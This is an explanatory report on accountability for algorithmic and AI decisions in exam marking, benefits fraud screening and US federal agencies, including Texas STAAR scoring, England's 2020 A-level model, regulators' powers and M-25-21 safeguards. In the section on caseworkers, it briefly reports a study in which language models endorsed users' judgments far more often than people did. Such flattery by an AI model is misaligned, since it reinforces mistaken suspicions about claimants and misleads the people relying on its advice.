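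The question of who answers for AI is becoming more urgent because exam bodies want to use it. FE News' *Digital Assessment* describes a survey in which more than 60% of responding awarding organisations called AI-assisted marking a priority, and 79% said clear regulatory guidance would help them innovate.

### Why agreement with examiners isn't enough

An exam board could test an AI marker by comparing its marks with those of experienced examiners. Williamson warns that good agreement doesn't show that the AI rewards the right things, since a machine and a person can reach the same mark from different features of an essay. Ofqual's rules require markers to consider all the admissible evidence, but an exam board using a large language model might be unable to show that the system had considered the second half of an answer.

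One study that Williamson reviews found that scoring engines built on a language model gave undeserved credit to answers with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. Another found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was better at predicting the writer's ethnicity than the essay's score when it was asked to score essays without being shown any examples. Newer models may do better, but an exam board would need evidence from its own students and questions. Even that evidence might not apply to the following summer's exams, because the company that owns the model might have updated it.

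Defenders of AI marking reply that human examiners are opaque too, since nobody can see inside an examiner's head to find out why an essay got 14 marks and not 15. Williamson cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's answer that important decisions don't rest on one person's reasoning. Exam boards train examiners on the same mark scheme, monitor their marking and correct those who drift from it. This is a good answer, but an exam board could apply some of the same checks to AI.

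Appeals are harder to adapt to AI marking. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he said the present system of second human reviews would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. But Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that he supports using AI to check examiners, for example by detecting unexpected patterns in their marking. If an examiner's marks suddenly became harsher on a Friday afternoon, a colleague might then review them.

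### Teachers who mark with a chatbot

Teachers mark some coursework that counts towards national qualifications, and they may already use AI to help. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the body that represents the main exam boards, lets each school decide whether to allow this. A human assessor must still review each piece of work in full, decide the mark whatever the AI suggests, and take responsibility for it. The guidance doesn't tell teachers to settle on a mark before looking at the AI's suggestion, which would be an easy protection against automation bias.

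Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, has called the policy preposterous, objecting that teachers had received no training in marking with AI and that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking* describes the guidance as new, but JCQ's April 2025 edition already contained the permission. The education secretary had told Parliament that she didn't believe AI had a place in marking students' work. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary marker, and Ofqual that it can't be the only one. JCQ's wording is stricter, because if a chatbot proposes every mark and a teacher reads the essays but changes none, AI isn't the only marker but may well be the primary one.

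The Department for Education leaves decisions about AI in ordinary schoolwork to schools. In its 2025 guidance on generative AI, it expects staff to check what a tool produces and holds the person who produces a document, together with their organisation, responsible for the content. The department's June 2025 training materials suggested using AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework. A teacher can follow this advice and still not know whether the tool marks down pupils who write in a second language, because one class is too small to show a pattern.

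### US guidance leaves the choice to states and districts

The US has no national equivalent of Ofqual. In July 2025 the Department of Education sent state and district leaders a letter about spending federal grants on AI. Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) lists the main uses covered by the letter as teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers. The department says existing programmes allow these uses if they comply with the law. The department's principles, according to K-12 Dive, include that educators should lead AI projects and that schools should introduce new tools transparently and protect students' data.

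The letter specifies what a district can buy, but "educator-led" doesn't define which educator must check a tool or whether that person can reject it. Federal law bars the department from directing what schools teach, so it could not simply choose a tool for them. Districts generally choose classroom software, and states run the annual tests that federal law requires. A district with one technology officer has the same responsibility for its choices as a district with a research department. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* proposes checking whether districts are ready before they receive the money and giving more help to those with less capacity.

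### How Texas scores written answers

Texas has used this freedom in its annual tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which include short written answers and longer essays. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has scored these first. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, sends at least 25% of the answers to human scorers and uses their scores to monitor the engine. Up to 75% of answers may therefore receive only a machine score. Ofqual's rule would forbid this in England if the engine counts as AI.

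The agency disputes that it uses artificial intelligence, but a district's chief academic officer told the San Antonio Report that it was hard to imagine how the scoring engine wasn't AI. People still score all the written answers on the Spanish-language tests.

An answer can go to a human scorer because the engine has low confidence in its score or because the answer looks unusual or off-topic. The agency also checks a random sample. When a person scores an answer the engine has sent on, the human score becomes the official one, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres.

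The Texas Education Agency reviewed the scoring engine's performance in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* and concluded that scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. When the engine had low confidence in a score, it sent the answer to a person. It did poorly on these answers, which the agency took as a sign that it was sending the right ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the engine scored other answers confidently but wrongly. The random sample can catch such errors, and every question in it met the agency's criteria. This is the best evidence in the engine's favour, although the agency was assessing its own system.

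### Asking for a new score

A parent who doubts a score can ask the school district's testing staff to request that a person rescore the answer, which costs $50. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the agency waives the fee if the score rises, but the Hays Free Press quotes the agency as saying it waives the fee if the score changes at all. ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI* says the school pays if the score stays the same. It also says that a higher score always counts for the student, but counts towards the school's public rating only if the request arrived in time.

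A low STAAR score does not affect a younger pupil's grades or progress, but high school students generally have to pass certain STAAR exams to graduate.

Dallas's school district asked for thousands of rescores, and about a third came back higher. If the district had to pay for the rest, every 1,000 requests would cost it about $33,000, so a poorer district might challenge far fewer scores. Because districts have good reason to pick answers that look underscored, especially near a pass mark, the result doesn't mean that a third of all Texas scores were too low.

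Dallas officials used the figure in a legal dispute over the state's school ratings. Scott Brister, an appeals court judge, was not persuaded. He wrote that rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'" (quoted in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*). His objection was reasonable, since two careful people can disagree about an essay. A fairer test would have several trained scorers mark a random set of answers without seeing the engine's scores, and would compare how often they disagreed with the engine and with one another.

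Rescoring also can't settle complaints about the scoring rules. Some districts noticed a sharp rise in zeros on the December 2023 tests. The agency attributed the change to the students, many of whom were retaking the exam, and pointed out that the redesigned test allowed a zero for an answer without coherent structure or evidence. If that rule is too harsh, a human scorer who applies it correctly will also give a zero.

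In 2025 a Texas legislator proposed banning AI from scoring written answers. The legislature separately voted to replace STAAR, the state's standardized test, with three shorter tests a year, starting in the 2027–28 school year.

### The A-level grades of 2020

When England graded its A-levels in 2020, the method itself was the problem. In March, the government closed schools because of COVID-19 and cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual designed a statistical model to set the grades instead. People had chosen every rule in the model, which wasn't AI in the modern sense.

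For each subject, schools sent in the grade that teachers thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest, with no ties. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, and on average they were. Teachers' grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% in 2019.

For larger classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and kept the ranking. It worked out what share of the class should get each grade with this formula:

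P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years. The term q is the share predicted for this year's class from national data and the class's earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the school's past classes, and r is the share of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Suppose 30% of a school's past students got a B, while the predictions were 40% for this year's class and 35% for past ones. If Ofqual had earlier results for 80% of this year's class, the share getting a B would be 30% plus 0.8 times 5 percentage points, or 34%.

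The model then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, and a final adjustment kept national results close to those of earlier years. A student's earlier results helped set the grades available to the class, but only the ranking determined which grade that student got. If a school's weakest student had failed in most earlier years, the lowest-ranked student in 2020 could fail too, even if the teacher had predicted a C.

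Small classes have too few past results for this to work. The model therefore used teachers' grades alone for groups of about five or fewer, and a mixture of teachers' grades and statistical predictions for groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grading. The share of entries getting an A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

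When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades in England were lower than teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade. About 2% were higher.

Individual appeals couldn't fix this. There was no exam paper to re-mark, and students weren't allowed to challenge their teacher's grade or ranking. A school could appeal if somebody had used the wrong data or, under a late concession, if its past results were a poor guide to this year's class. But an outstanding student at a school with weak past results usually had no such error to cite, because the model had worked as Ofqual designed it.

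The government tried to fix the system by promising appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Two days later, after protests and threats of legal action, students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. By then, some universities had filled their places. The reversal was fairer to the students whose grades had fallen, but it also brought back the generous grading that the model was meant to prevent, which made 2020 grades harder to compare with those of other years.

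### Who can question the method

A person who checks a mark needs the student's answer, the mark scheme and the authority to change the result. Someone who questions the method needs results from many students, some knowledge of how the system reached them and authority over the organisation that uses it. Teachers in 2020 had none of these. They had supplied the rankings but couldn't see how a ranking would turn into a grade until the results came out.

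Errors in the method can also go unnoticed when the software is simple. In June 2026, Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 over wrong results in IELTS, an English test often taken for visas and university admission. Its software compared the words candidates typed into gaps with answers experts set in advance. For two years it marked some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. It gave 62,794 people an incorrect listening or reading result, and the overall scores of 21,717 people later had to change, mostly upwards. Ofqual doesn't class this software as AI, so the ban on AI as sole marker doesn't apply.

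A candidate who asked for a re-mark could at best have corrected their own result. Cambridge English found the pattern of errors in September 2025, while updating its error-monitoring system, and told the regulator, Ofqual. Ofqual criticised the company's monitoring, and could punish the company because Ofqual hadn't built or run the software itself.

Ofqual designed the 2020 grading model and was also the regulator responsible for fair grades, so a student who thought the model unfair had no separate exam regulator to turn to. In Texas, the state agency similarly runs the scoring engine, sets the criteria for judging it and publishes the results. A district that objects to the engine itself has to go to court or to the legislature.

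## Oversight bodies and what their mandates cover

Ofqual could fine Cambridge English because it supervised the company from outside. A benefits claimant who thinks a fraud model is unfair needs a similar outside body. A caseworker or appeal officer can correct the decision in her case, but the model will keep flagging other people until somebody with wider powers examines it.

Whether an oversight body can help someone affected by an AI system depends on which systems it supervises and whether it can demand information, stop a system, look at individual cases and take complaints from the people affected. The table covers these points for the main civilian bodies in the EU, the US and the UK.

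| Body | Systems it supervises | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a system? | Does it see individual cases? | Can an affected person complain to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose AI models, and products the same company builds on them | Yes, from the provider | It can require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model | No | The formal route is for companies that build on a model |
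| National market surveillance authorities (EU) | AI systems under the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Only as evidence about a system | Yes, but it can't change the decision |
| Fundamental-rights bodies (EU) | Uses on the AI Act's high-risk list | Yes, documents the Act requires | No, but they can ask for a test | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Data protection authorities (EU) | Anything that processes personal data | Yes | Yes, by banning the processing | Yes | Yes |
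| Chief AI Officer (US) | The agency's own AI | Through the agency's own records | Yes, if high-impact AI lacks the required safeguards | No | No right to |
| Agency AI governance board (US) | The agency's use of AI in general | Through its members | No express power | No | No |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Anything that processes personal data | Yes | Yes, by ordering the processing to end | Yes | Yes |
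| Equality and Human Rights Commission (UK) | Compliance with equality law | Yes, in a formal investigation | Indirectly, through notices and the courts | A few | It can support a court case but doesn't decide complaints |

### Four kinds of European regulator

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, mostly supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a model's provider, test the model and require the provider to withdraw it. It supervises a finished product only if the same company made both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. A fraud model that a benefits office trained on its own past claims is outside the AI Office's remit.

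That model would fall under the national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys and machines off the market. Under the AI Act, the authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, if those aren't enough, its source code. It can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and ban it from the national market if the provider does neither. It can also overrule a provider that has wrongly classified its product as a procedural tool.

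Anyone who believes somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to this authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account when it plans its inspections, but it can't restore a claimant's payment. It may also have less power over public agencies than over companies, because each country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. The oversight duties for benefits systems don't start until December 2027, so the authority has little to enforce against a benefits office before then.

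Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and some ombudsmen, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for uses on the high-risk list if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal routed their requests for documents through that authority too. This would spare agencies some duplicate requests but make the rights bodies depend on another regulator's cooperation.

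An equality body that takes complaints may be the best placed of these bodies to notice a pattern. If 40 part-time cleaners complain about stopped payments, it can compare their accounts with the model's documented tests. An inspector who starts with the documents may not know to check how the model treats part-time cleaners.

Data protection authorities have the most useful powers over a benefits office today. They can demand information and ban an organisation from processing personal data, which stops it from using any model that needs the data. People can complain to an authority, and can go to court if it does nothing. In 2020, Austria's authority prohibited the public employment service from using an algorithm that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work. A court lifted the prohibition within months, and a higher court reopened the case in 2023.

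A successful complaint to a data protection authority might not get the claimant her money. The authority can find that the office unlawfully made a solely automated decision, but her entitlement to the benefit is decided in the ordinary appeal.

### American agencies oversee themselves

US federal agencies mostly supervise their own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, gave every agency head 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Agency heads can choose someone who already has another job, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The 24 main agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for IT, budgets, privacy, civil rights and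 legal advice.

The officer has two jobs that can conflict. Agencies appoint the officer "to champion their agency's AI goals", and the same person oversees compliance with the rules for high-impact AI. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks a required safeguard, unless the officer waives the safeguard. To do so, the officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The agency normally has to publish a summary as well, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver.

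A more junior official will often decide whether to accept a system's risks. M-25-21 requires agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" do this, and encourages agencies to choose the person responsible for the programme's results. In a benefits agency, that could be a manager with a target for reducing fraud. A colleague who didn't help to develop the system must first review the assessment of its effects. The manager has to see the colleague's comments, but the memorandum doesn't require the manager to act on them.

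Internal overseers can learn about an AI system before anyone uses it. Veterans Affairs lost much of this advantage because its local staff could buy AI without formal approval from the Chief AI Officer's team.

Claimants have almost no role in this arrangement. Agencies must offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and can use an appeals process they already have. They must also let the public send feedback where appropriate. But the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", according to a footnote, so claimants can't sue an agency merely for ignoring the memorandum. They would need another legal argument, such as a breach of benefits law or of the constitutional right to due process. A council of Chief AI Officers, which OMB chairs, coordinates the agencies' use of AI but does not hear claimants'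 cases. The council closes in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors who assess the safety of the companies' AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead on "super intelligence", Gizmodo reported. Neither the accord nor the appointment appears to cover decisions that agencies make with AI. A benefits agency that bought a model from one of the signatories would still rely mainly on its own Chief AI Officer for oversight.

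### Thirteen British regulators and no coordinator

At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some cover one sector, such as Ofqual for exams. Benefits have no sector regulator, so oversight of DWP's Advances model falls mainly to bodies that each cover one kind of harm across all sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) handles the use of personal data, and since 2022 has generally preferred reprimanding public bodies to fining them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission handles discrimination.

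Suppose a claimant believes the model flagged her because of her age. The ICO could examine how DWP used her data, the equality commission could examine whether DWP discriminated, and an appeal could settle whether she was entitled to the money. All three reviews could be done properly without anyone checking whether the model, the caseworker's instructions and the appeals process work together.

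*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly complains that across the whole country "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that this leaves gaps in which people suffer harm and get no redress. The committee also thought that the companies developing AI have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use it. The committee, which opened its inquiry in July 2025, has members from both Houses and can't take up individual cases.

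The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new independent regulator. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the regulator would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. AI that poses a high risk to human rights would need approval before use, and organisations would have to disclose when they use a system with significant effects on people. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that the regulator could take systems off the market. The committee also asks for clearer rules on automated decisions, because it doesn't think having a person in the loop is enough to make human involvement meaningful.

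The single point of contact may be the most useful of these proposals for the claimant, because she wouldn't have to work out whether her problem concerned data or discrimination before asking for help. But she would still need the ordinary appeal to get her money.

Not everybody thinks a new regulator is necessary. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection are complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators that gave evidence in February asked for more money and closer cooperation. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*, an article from the law firm Brabners, that one body for every sector could lack specialist knowledge and apply the same approach everywhere. Their concern is reasonable, since someone who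 can judge software for heart disease may know nothing about marking essays. A body that only coordinated the existing regulators would need much less expertise. It could pass each complaint to the right regulator and notice when no regulator was responsible, although it couldn't withdraw a dangerous system itself.

A second parliamentary committee, on business and science, also wants a statutory regulator. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a regulator that could pause risky training, require independent checks of safety claims and prohibit deployment. The plan focuses on companies that develop powerful models, so it would probably do less for someone flagged by an ordinary fraud model.

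The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November 2026, and no reply appears to be public. Ministers told Parliament in July 2024 that they would seek legislation on the most powerful models. In January 2025 they agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and promised a consultation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). No bill had followed by the time the human rights committee reported. A law on the most powerful models might not have covered decisions made in a benefits office.

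### Green's case against relying on the caseworker

Many of these rules assume that a person checks an algorithm's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments expect too much of that person. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. This includes a caseworker deciding what to do with a flag, but not a regulator inspecting the model.

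Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by their main principle. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasize that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human input. He found the documents through searches and earlier literature, so the proportions may not hold for all such policies. His argument doesn't depend on the proportions, though, because he thinks all three approaches have the same faults.

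Governments like these policies because they seem to offer both an algorithm's consistent predictions and the judgment of a caseworker, who reviews each output and can notice when a claimant's circumstances are unusual.

The first flaw Green finds is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He bases this on experiments and other research into how people use algorithmic advice. The second flaw follows from the first. If the law permits a bad model as long as a caseworker makes the final decision, the agency can use the model while the caseworker takes the blame for its mistakes. The policy then gives everyone a false sense of security, and the agency has less reason to ask whether it should use the model at all.

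Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or let them decide alone. He proposes that an agency get approval in two stages before using one in high-stakes decisions:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, the agency can't use it, even with a person checking. The agency must also provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
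2. The agency publishes this justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Under this rule, DWP would have had to publish evidence about its Advances model before using it to screen anyone. The evidence would have needed to show that caseworkers who don't know about the model correct its mistakes. Ideally, it would also have revealed that the model worked less well for some age groups, which DWP found later. DWP might reasonably reply that too much detail would help fraudsters, but it could publish error rates and the results of tests on caseworkers without revealing what triggers a flag.

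Existing rules cover parts of the first stage. M-25-21 requires an assessment before an agency uses high-impact AI, and Article 27 of the AI Act will require many public bodies to describe their human oversight. Neither rule explicitly requires proof that a caseworker catches wrong outputs. The Joint Committee's plan would require approval for high-risk systems, but Green also wants the public to have a say.

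Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that many bad results come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended, so a reviewer at the end of the process sees the effects of choices made much earlier. England's 2020 A-level grades are an example. Santoro wants officials to set limits, before deployment, on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone.

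### Would approval in advance work?

A national agency could pay for a trial in which caseworkers review claims with planted errors, but a small council probably couldn't. Green would require such evidence only for high-stakes decisions, and councils that buy the same product could share one trial. But the results might not apply to every council, because a check that works when staff have 20 minutes for each file may not work when they have two.

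Approval also takes time, and delaying a good model may leave claimants with worse decisions. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than officials. An agency could start with a small pilot, which M-25-21 allows without all the usual safeguards if the Chief AI Officer certifies it.

Ludlam and colleagues point out that developers keep changing AI after its release. If every retraining needed public approval, a known fault might stay in place for months. A more sensible rule would require new approval only when a change makes the earlier evidence misleading, which is close to M-25-21's definition of a significant modification.

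Public approval seems the weakest part of the proposal. A consultation on a fraud model will probably attract suppliers and campaign groups, but very few people whose payments were stopped by mistake. Most voters don't claim the benefit, and they may be content with a model that catches fraud even if it also stops payments to a few thousand innocent claimants. Green's first stage offers some protection, because a system that violates fundamental rights should fail there even if it is popular. But the agency itself writes the justification for that stage. If hardly anyone reads it, public approval could legitimise a bad system much as a caseworker's signature does now. An independent regulator with the power to reject the agency's evidence would make this less likely.

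Even a well-tested model will sometimes be wrong about a particular person. It may flag a self-employed claimant who earns most of her money in one month, and somebody has to read her file to see why. Under Green's rule, an agency would keep a caseworker's check if the evidence showed that it worked. If no check worked, the agency would have to do without the algorithm, and caseworkers would go back to deciding alone, with their old mistakes. His demand for evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions is important because, without that comparison, an agency could reject a flawed combination of model and caseworker in favour of something worse.

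### The people around the caseworker

Isabella Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop*, an essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc, that how well someone oversees AI depends largely on their relationships with other people, though she accepts that the system's design also matters. She draws on research suggesting that professionals in fields as different as radiology and policing develop expertise through contact with others. A caseworker, for example, may learn from colleagues how to spot cases that an AI system has wrongly flagged.

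AI can weaken these contacts. A caseworker who sees a precise-looking risk score may feel no need to ask anyone else. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a claim looks fraudulent, it may agree with a suspicion that a colleague would have challenged.

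Overseers also need contact with developers and with the people they make decisions about. Banks wants developers to study how an office really works, and professionals to help them choose data and monitor the model. DWP's caseworkers can't easily help in this way, because they don't know that a model sent them the claim. If the model keeps flagging market traders with irregular incomes, each caseworker may clear the traders in their own queue without anyone telling the developers.

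In her essay, Banks offers a theory but doesn't test whether offices with better working relationships catch more errors, or assign anyone the duty to build those relationships. M-25-21 goes a small way towards this by requiring agencies, where appropriate, to collect feedback from the people who use a system and take it into account. A regulator could ask for more, such as a monthly meeting at which caseworkers show developers the flags they rejected. An office that judges caseworkers on volume would have to lower its targets to make time for the meeting.

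## Which systems government inventories and audits cover

Claimants can't challenge a fraud model, and regulators can't inspect it, unless they know the agency uses it. Most US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI systems each year and mark the high-impact ones. That label matters more than being on the list, because only high-impact systems have to meet the government's minimum safeguards.

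### The "principal basis" test

Vought's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for decisions that have legal force or otherwise significantly affect people's rights or safety. That covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit and government services. A benefits agency can't avoid the label just by having a caseworker sign each decision, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

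The agency can argue instead that its caseworkers don't rely on the output enough to make it a principal basis for the result. Under the memorandum, AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis, and there is no set way to measure reliance. But the phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so a fraud score might qualify even if the caseworker's own reading of the file counts just as much.

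M-25-21 also lists 15 purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The benefits entry covers applications, continued eligibility, penalties and fraud detection. The immigration entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, including for asylum, detention and travel approval. Other entries include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal staff.

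An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why a system doesn't meet the definition. The officer can overrule the official, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. The presumption is limited because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Stopping a benefit counts as serious under the list, but an agency can still say that its model only advises on that decision.

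### The seven safeguards

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for each high-impact system, or else safely stop using it:

- Test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can feed it sample cases and examine the answers.
- Assess its effects in writing, including the quality of the data, the costs and the possible harm to people's rights, and get an independent review of the assessment.
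- Monitor it for faults and for changes in how people use it.
- Train the staff who operate it, and assess whether they can interpret its output.
- Provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

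The fifth practice comes closest to requiring meaningful human involvement but is also the vaguest. The memorandum doesn't say how long a caseworker should have for each file or what information should be on the screen, so an office that gives caseworkers two minutes per file could plausibly claim to comply.

### Systems that escape the safeguards

Chief AI Officers must tell OMB within 30 days of waiving a safeguard. Waivers appear to be rare. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified one, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory document-search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

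M-25-21 exempts pilots that are small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply whatever safeguards are practicable. Pilots are a sensible way to learn about a system before relying on it, but a fraud model can still stop a payment someone needs for rent during one, and the memo sets no numerical limit on claimants or months.

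The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules people have written. A program that stops payments whenever a claimant's reported earnings exceed a limit could affect far more people than a machine-learning model that flags a few hundred files. Yet the agency wouldn't have to list or test that program under M-25-21. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using a simple averaging rule, without learning from data.

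OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify certain everyday uses of common commercial software on a form instead of describing each one, unless a use was high-impact. If a caseworker asks an office chatbot to summarize a claim, the public may therefore learn only that the agency has a chatbot.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025. They classed 445 (12%) as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The list leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

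Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the growth in AI uses disclosed by federal agencies since 2024 as 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives it as nearly 70%. The articles used different editions of the 2024 list as their baseline. The 105% figure starts from the 1,757 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* on 17 December 2024. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and the lower figure starts from the updated list, which according to FedScoop reached 2,133. The lower figure is better because it compares two fuller lists.

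Even that rate probably overstates how fast agencies adopted AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which the agency said was mainly because it had begun to include research and development. Reported uses across the rest of the government grew by about 51%.

The number of agencies also varies by source. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 41 agencies with documented uses in 2025. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's data file, also lists 41. Government Executive reported 56 "submitting agencies" without explaining the figure. The other 15 may have sent OMB a return that listed no individual uses. For 2024, the December edition covered 37 agencies, while the updated edition covered 41, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026).

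Many of the 3,611 uses weren't affecting anyone yet. According to AI Analytics, agencies had 1,040 in operation, 440 in pilots and 1,479 at an earlier stage. They had retired 314, and the other 338 fit none of these groups.

### How many systems report each safeguard

The table shows what agencies reported about all 445 high-impact systems, using AI Analytics' counts. It has eight rows because agencies report the independent review separately from the impact assessment.

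| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Continuing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Staff training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

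An agency that left an answer blank may still have put safeguards in place. VA added the safeguard fields to its inventory only in April, so its 215 systems could account for about two-thirds of the missing answers. Systems still in development also don't need the safeguards yet.

Neither Brookings nor AI Analytics says how many of the 445 systems are in use. VA had 90 in use after its April update, which suggests a total of no more than about 325 across the government. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information, so unfinished projects can't explain most of the missing information.

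Among the systems with answers, agencies reported a working appeal process for 16 and declared appeals not applicable for 34, in some cases because the law precludes them. The lack of an appeal process matters more to someone whose payment has stopped than a missing form about the model's training data.

### What happened at the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April 2026. The table gives the main results.

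| Agency | What it told FedScoop or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had all the safeguards in place and had paused or dropped anything that fell short. It listed one high-impact system. |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact systems in use. It retired four others or moved them back to development. |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. |
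| State | Retired one high-impact system and gave no information about appeals for the other two. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system. Its one high-impact system in use hadn't met all the requirements. |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and without risk levels. |
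| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and didn't respond. |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had no safeguards to report, because they hadn't identified any high-impact systems.

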